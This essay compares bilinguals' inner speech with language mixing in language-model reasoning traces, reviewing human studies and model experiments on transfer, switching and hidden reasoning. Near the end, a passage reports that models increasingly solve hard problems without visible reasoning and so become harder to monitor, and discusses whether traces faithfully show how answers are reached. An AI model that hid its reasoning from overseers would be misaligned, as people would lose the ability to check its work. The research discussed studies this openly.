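Inner speech may also feel different in a person's first language. *Linguistic repertoire size and language experience increase auditory verbal imagery vividness* (Wieser, Chauvin and Lœvenbruck, 2026) reports a pilot survey in which 42 people who spoke at least three languages rated their inner voice as more vivid in their first language than in later ones. They also rated it as more vivid in languages they knew well and used often.

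Researchers in several fields are becoming interested in inner speech, according to *Inner Speech and Language Choice Among Bilingual Adults* (2026), a review of methods for studying it. Questionnaires about inner speech require people to generalise about something they rarely pay attention to. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough report that these questionnaires are often reliable but can correlate only weakly with each other. The weak correlations may mean that the questionnaires are poor measures, or that they measure different aspects of inner speech. The language of the questionnaire could also matter, because people answering in English may more easily remember thoughts they had in English.

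### Interrupting people during the day

Experience sampling avoids some of these problems by asking people what is in their minds at random moments. In *Spontaneous inner speech in multilinguals* (2025), researchers sent two phone prompts a day for two weeks to 49 women in Israel whose first language was Arabic. The women switched languages more in their inner speech when the language around them was more mixed, but their mood made no difference. Education and proficiency in Hebrew, the country's majority language, explained most of the differences between participants, while proficiency in English did not. If surroundings have this influence, a person's inner language could change during the day as she moves between home and work.

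Russell Hurlburt developed a more demanding version called Descriptive Experience Sampling. Participants carry a beeper and write down what was in their minds just before each beep. An interviewer later discusses these moments with them in detail. Participants sometimes describe a definite thought without any words or images, such as wondering whether a shop is still open. Hurlburt calls this unsymbolised thinking. As Alderson-Day and Fernyhough point out, the results can contradict people's questionnaire answers, but critics worry that the long interviews shape what participants report.

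People also differ in how much inner speech they have. Nedergaard and Lupyan, in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, describe a range from almost constant to none. They compared 46 adults who reported little inner speech with 47 who reported a lot. Those with little did worse on a test of memory for words and had more trouble judging whether words rhymed. These self-reports therefore reflect a real difference, even if inaccurate in detail.

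Even when someone has inner speech, it may not clearly belong to a language. Fernyhough has proposed that inner speech is normally condensed, with much of its sound and grammar missing, and expands into fuller sentences under stress or when a task is difficult. A Polish–English bilingual could probably identify the language of a full sentence in her head, but she might not be able to do so for a condensed thought, which may be close to pure meaning.

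### Sums learned in one language

Elizabeth Spelke noticed that she could easily tell American friends her summer address in France but not her phone number. To give them the number, she had to say it in French, picture the digits and then read them off in English. *Language and number* (Spelke and Tsivkin, 2001) turned this observation into a test that doesn't depend on what people say about their thoughts.

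Spelke and Tsivkin recruited eight students in the United States who grew up speaking Russian and started English at 13 or later. The students practised some problems in Russian and others in English, then answered all of them in both languages. Some problems required an exact answer, such as whether fifty-four plus forty-eight was one hundred two or ninety-two, with every number written as a word. Others required an estimate, such as whether the cube root of twenty-nine was closer to three or four.

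The students did exact sums faster in the language in which they had practised them, even when that language was English, although they normally did arithmetic in Russian. The language of practice made no difference for estimates.

Practice at reading particular number words could have produced this result. To check, Spelke and Tsivkin used half of the numbers in both languages, but in different problems. When students switched to the unpractised language, they took 2,840 milliseconds on problems with these numbers and 2,741 on the rest, so familiarity with the words didn't help.

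Exact sums and cube roots differ in other ways, so a second experiment used the same additions for exact and approximate answers. Four students learned the exact sums, and four learned to choose the nearest multiple of ten. Again, students were faster in the language of practice only for exact sums. In a third experiment, students learned invented history and geography lessons. They retrieved exact numbers more effectively in the language of the lesson, but recalled other facts, such as where a group of farmers had met, equally well in both languages.

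Multiplication didn't fit this pattern. Students did better in the language they had practiced in, whether they needed an exact product or an estimate. Spelke and Tsivkin suggest that even estimating a product requires working out part of it exactly, but the students made so many errors that the multiplication result is hard to interpret.

The students also practised each problem many times, and Spelke and Tsivkin acknowledge that the students may have stored the exact sums as strings of words. If so, the experiment may show more about memorised wording than about calculation. But the students still solved practised sums faster than new ones in the other language, so something carried over. They may have remembered part of the answer without its wording, or quickly translated the question back into the language they had practised in.

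In *Language and the Algebraic Mind*, Zhou, Qin and Roberts report a similar experiment with 39 Chinese students who were stronger in Chinese than in English. When the students multiplied in English, those who had practised in English took 2,971 milliseconds and those who had practised in Chinese took 3,773. When they multiplied in Chinese, the language of practice made little difference (1,975 against 1,906). Zhou and colleagues suspect that students who practised in English silently translated the problems into Chinese, which would have given them practice in both languages.

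The students also learned an invented rule, A # B = A × B + A − B. For "six # eight", they had to choose between "six × eight + six − eight" and "six × eight + eight − six". The language of practice had no significant effect, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that learning algebra doesn't necessarily depend on language. But the students could choose correctly by checking the order of the words, without working out that the answer was 46. The evidence for no effect is also weak, because students tested in Chinese were almost half a second faster if they had practised in Chinese (1,798 against 2,290 milliseconds).

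### Testing what a model knows in two languages

The equivalent test for a model would teach it something in one language and ask for it in another. Lim, Aji and Cohn (2025), in *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance*, come fairly close. They gave versions of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 the same multiple-choice questions in many languages and measured how often a correct answer in language A went with a correct answer in language B:

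transfer from A to B = questions answered correctly in both / questions answered correctly in A

On general knowledge and problem-solving questions in 15 languages, the smallest Qwen model had an average accuracy of 48% and an average transfer score of 0.66. If its successes in different languages were unrelated, the transfer score would be about 0.48, because answering a question correctly in one language would make a correct answer in another no more likely. The higher score suggests that its successes are related, but it doesn't show that knowledge moved between languages, because some questions are easier in every language and the model may have learned the same fact separately in several.

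Lim and colleagues then used steering vectors to push the models' hidden states towards those for the same questions in English. This made the answers more like the English ones and improved the accuracy of the smaller models. Pushing the states the other way lowered accuracy. Lim and colleagues interpret this as access to a shared space of meanings that lies close to English. It could also mean that the models simply answer questions better when their hidden states resemble those for English.

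To match Spelke and Tsivkin's experiment more closely, researchers could invent facts that no training text contains, such as the number of arches in a fictional bridge. They would train one copy of a model on these facts in Russian and another in English, then question both copies in both languages. Each fact would include an exact number and something less precise, such as whether the bridge is long or short. The numbers would have to be written as words, because a model may use the same tokens for "347" in every language. If models resemble the students, each copy should find the exact numbers harder to retrieve in the language it didn't learn them in.

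### Why traces mix languages

In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), Li, Xin and colleagues looked for the stage of training at which models start to mix English and Chinese. They gave several models MATH500, a set of 500 maths problems, in both languages. On the Chinese problems, Qwen2.5-32B switched languages in 14.8% of its answers, and a version with further training on human-written answers and human preferences switched in 8.8%. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model from the same family, switched in 77.4%, with an average of seven switches per problem. On the English problems, it switched in only 0.6%.

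Developers train such reasoning models with reinforcement learning in which a program checks the final answer. This training makes successful attempts more likely, whatever language they are in. Li and colleagues found that a smaller model mixed languages more and more during this training. Its mixed-language answers also scored better than its single-language ones, so training reinforced the mixing.

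The DeepSeek models fit this account less well. R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning but no reward for keeping to one language, switched languages in 10.9% of its answers to Chinese problems. R1, which had such a reward, switched in 27.1%. Reinforcement learning can therefore encourage mixing, but the amount seems to depend on the rest of the training.

Li and colleagues describe four kinds of switch in QwQ-32B-Preview:

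- It used a short phrase that was more precise or took fewer tokens, such as "undefined" for division by zero.
- It used English for technical terms, such as "Pythagorean identity".
- It used English for stock phrases, such as "wait a minute" and "Final Answer".
- It changed language completely when it was stuck.

A Chinese student who learned maths from English textbooks might do much the same. Switches were also slightly more frequent in longer answers, and harder problems led to longer answers. But even this model wrote only about 4% of its tokens in English when the problem was in Chinese, so it still reasoned mostly in Chinese.

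Li and colleagues tested whether mixing languages helps by preventing the model from producing English words. Its accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on the Chinese version of MATH500, but it did better without English on fill-in-the-blank problems from the Chinese college entrance exam. A classifier that predicted which language switches would help, and steered the model accordingly, raised accuracy by 2.9 points.

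But blocking English also removes phrases like "wait a minute", which may prompt the model to check its work, and forces the model to use words to which it assigns lower probability. Either effect could have caused the fall in accuracy. The improvement on the exam problems shows that blocking English isn't always disruptive, but it doesn't show that English contributed to the reasoning on MATH500.

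### How models differ from people

Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Think Multilingual, Not Harder*, studied about 14,000 reasoning traces from 17 models in 23 languages. They classified language switches by function (their purpose), form (how often they occur and how much text they cover) and coherence (whether the text sounds natural and the words have the right meaning).

Language switching serves some similar functions in models and bilingual people. Models often translated part of a question into a language with more training text, or quoted the question in its original language while reasoning in another. Bilinguals switch to a stronger language when they can't express something in a weaker one, and they quote people in the original language.

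But when the question was in Arabic, Hindi or Thai, mixed traces were often mostly in Chinese, while most other languages led to traces that were mainly in English. Few Hindi speakers would switch to Chinese when they got stuck. Even one who knew Chinese well would have a reason to avoid it in conversation, because most of the people she talks to wouldn't understand. A model that only has to get the right answer has no such reason.

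Lin and Jurgens also found that traces were more likely to end in a correct answer when the switched words had the right meaning, but whether the switches sounded natural made no significant difference. In Burmese, for example, models mixed languages smoothly but often used the wrong words.

Irregular switching went with wrong answers. Lin and Jurgens measured this with

burstiness = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

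where μ is the average length of the stretches in one language and σ is their standard deviation. Four stretches of ten words each give −1. Three stretches of one word followed by one of 37 give about 0.2. Lin and Jurgens conclude that random switching doesn't help. Their analysis took the difficulty of the questions into account, but a model that is failing to solve a particular problem may start to switch erratically because it is failing.

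### When harder problems change the language

In the traces Li and colleagues studied, difficulty affected language mixing gradually. Shafique and Marchisio (2026) found in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs* that difficulty can also make a model abandon a language almost completely. They gave models maths problems at four levels of difficulty and told them to reason and answer in the language of the problem. The table compares DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's results at the easiest level, school maths, with its results at the next level, high-school and university problems.

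| Language | Traces in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 97.9%, then 1.6% | 47.5%, then 50.9% |
| Swahili | 89.9%, then 1.9% | 4.5%, then 35.7% |
| Telugu | 99.2%, then 11.7% | 22.9%, then 41.9% |

The model solved more of the harder problems than of the easier ones. Shafique and Marchisio think this is because it shifted to a language it handles better. This is plausible, especially for Swahili, in which it could hardly solve anything. But the two levels contain different problems, and the easier school problems may require more reading and the harder ones more use of formulas. Giving the model the same problems and varying only the language of the trace would distinguish between these explanations.

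Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking behaved differently. It never reasoned in Arabic at any level, even when told to, and its traces showed no sudden change in any of the eight languages.

### Cutting a trace short

If a model already knows the answer before it has written much, the language of the trace may have little to do with how it found that answer. Liu and colleagues tested this by cutting traces short. They used maths problems in 11 languages and three models of different sizes that had learned to reason from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Their method had four steps:

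1. They began the trace with a phrase in the language of the problem, so that the model would reason in that language.
2. They let the model write a complete trace and kept only part of it, such as the first 10% of the sentences.
3. They added the marker that ends a trace and asked for the answer immediately.
4. They checked whether the correct answer had already appeared in the part they kept.

The last step matters because a model that has already written the answer only needs to copy it. Suppose a model gets 60% of the problems right with half the trace visible, and the answer is already in the text for a quarter of those. This cut contributes 0.60 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 to Liu and colleagues' latent reasoning score, which averages such values over all the cuts.

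On school-level problems in languages such as English, French and Chinese, the largest model answered about 20% correctly on a single attempt without writing a trace. The table gives its results over all the cuts. The last column, the score divided by the accuracy, is not in the paper.

| Language | Average accuracy | Latent reasoning score | Score as a share of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.75 | 0.53 | 71% |
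| French | 0.64 | 0.51 | 80% |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.45 | 64% |
| Swahili | 0.38 | 0.30 | 79% |
| Telugu | 0.39 | 0.30 | 77% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that hidden reasoning is much weaker in Swahili and Telugu. However, the lower Swahili score may mainly reflect that the model is worse at Swahili. The model got fewer problems right in Swahili than in English, but when it did get one right, it was no more likely to have written the answer first (last column).

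The model could also have remembered the answers from its training. Liu and colleagues took problems that it had solved without a reasoning trace and changed one number in each. The model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English problems and 47% of the Japanese ones. About a tenth of the changes didn't change the correct answer, so these figures are somewhat too high. When the researchers reworded the English problems without changing their meaning, the model still got 81% right. Memory therefore explains some of the early answers but probably not most of them.

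On competition problems, early answers almost disappeared and the English score fell from 0.53 to 0.06, so the model did seem to need its trace for these. But a model can also score low because it writes the answer early. Nemotron-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, scored only 0.11 on the school problems in English, although its average accuracy was 0.88. It often wrote the correct answer in the first fifth of the trace and then kept checking it. The method doesn't count an answer that is already in the text, so it can't show whether Nemotron had computed the answer before writing it.

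The method can't identify the language of the hidden computation either. Liu and colleagues used the logit lens to follow the correct answer through the layers, but the answers were numbers in digits, which are the same in all 11 languages. (An earlier section discusses their claim that the models follow an English-centred pathway.)

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before their release, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. A Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take strong maths students about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. The limit for earlier models was problems that would take about six minutes. The competition results of Liu and colleagues therefore show only what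 their own models needed to write down.

### Using traces as evidence

A trace is much easier to study than inner speech. Every token that a model writes becomes part of its input, so researchers can change the text and see what happens next. If a trace contains "6 × 8 = 48", they can replace 48 with 46. If the error carries through to the final answer, the model was using that line. If the answer stays correct and the model never mentions a mistake, it probably worked out the number in some other way.

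Psychologists can interfere with a person's inner speech, though they can't rewrite it. In one method, people repeat the days of the week aloud while they do another task, which makes it hard to talk to themselves silently. Doing two things at once is hard anyway, so researchers compare this with tapping out a pattern by hand during the same task. If repeating words disrupts the task more than tapping does, the task probably relies on inner speech.

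Experiments that remove a trace need a similar control. Each token gives a model another pass through its layers, so a long trace could help by providing more computation, even if its words didn't matter. Researchers could replace the trace with meaningless text of the same length. If the model then did as badly as with no trace, the content of the original must have mattered.

To test whether the language itself matters, researchers could stop a mixed trace halfway, translate its English phrases into Chinese and let the model continue in any language. This would keep the content that Li and colleagues lost when they blocked English. Because translation can introduce mistakes, researchers should also translate other traces into a third language and back as a comparison. If accuracy fell only when the English phrases became Chinese, this would show that the model depends on their language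 as well as their meaning.

A model's reasoning trace, like a person's report of their thoughts, can leave out the reasoning that produced the answer. The writer Zhengdao Ye, who moved from China to Australia, has described hearing herself speak English while the substance of her thoughts seemed to be Chinese. Similarly, a model that has to write its reasoning in Bengali could produce fluent sentences that contribute little to the answer. The comparison isn't exact, because Ye was describing her thoughts, whereas a trace is part of the model's reasoning, even if it can be incomplete.

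For some tasks, the question of which language someone thinks in may have no answer. The bilingual students in Spelke and Tsivkin's study could estimate a cube root equally well in Russian and English, and nothing in the results suggests that they used either language to do it. The question may also have no answer for a model that produces the right digits before it has written a word. It is more useful to ask whether changing the language makes a particular task harder. By that test, a student might depend on English for the sums she practised in English, on Russian for adding up a restaurant bill, and on neither for guessing how many people are in a room.
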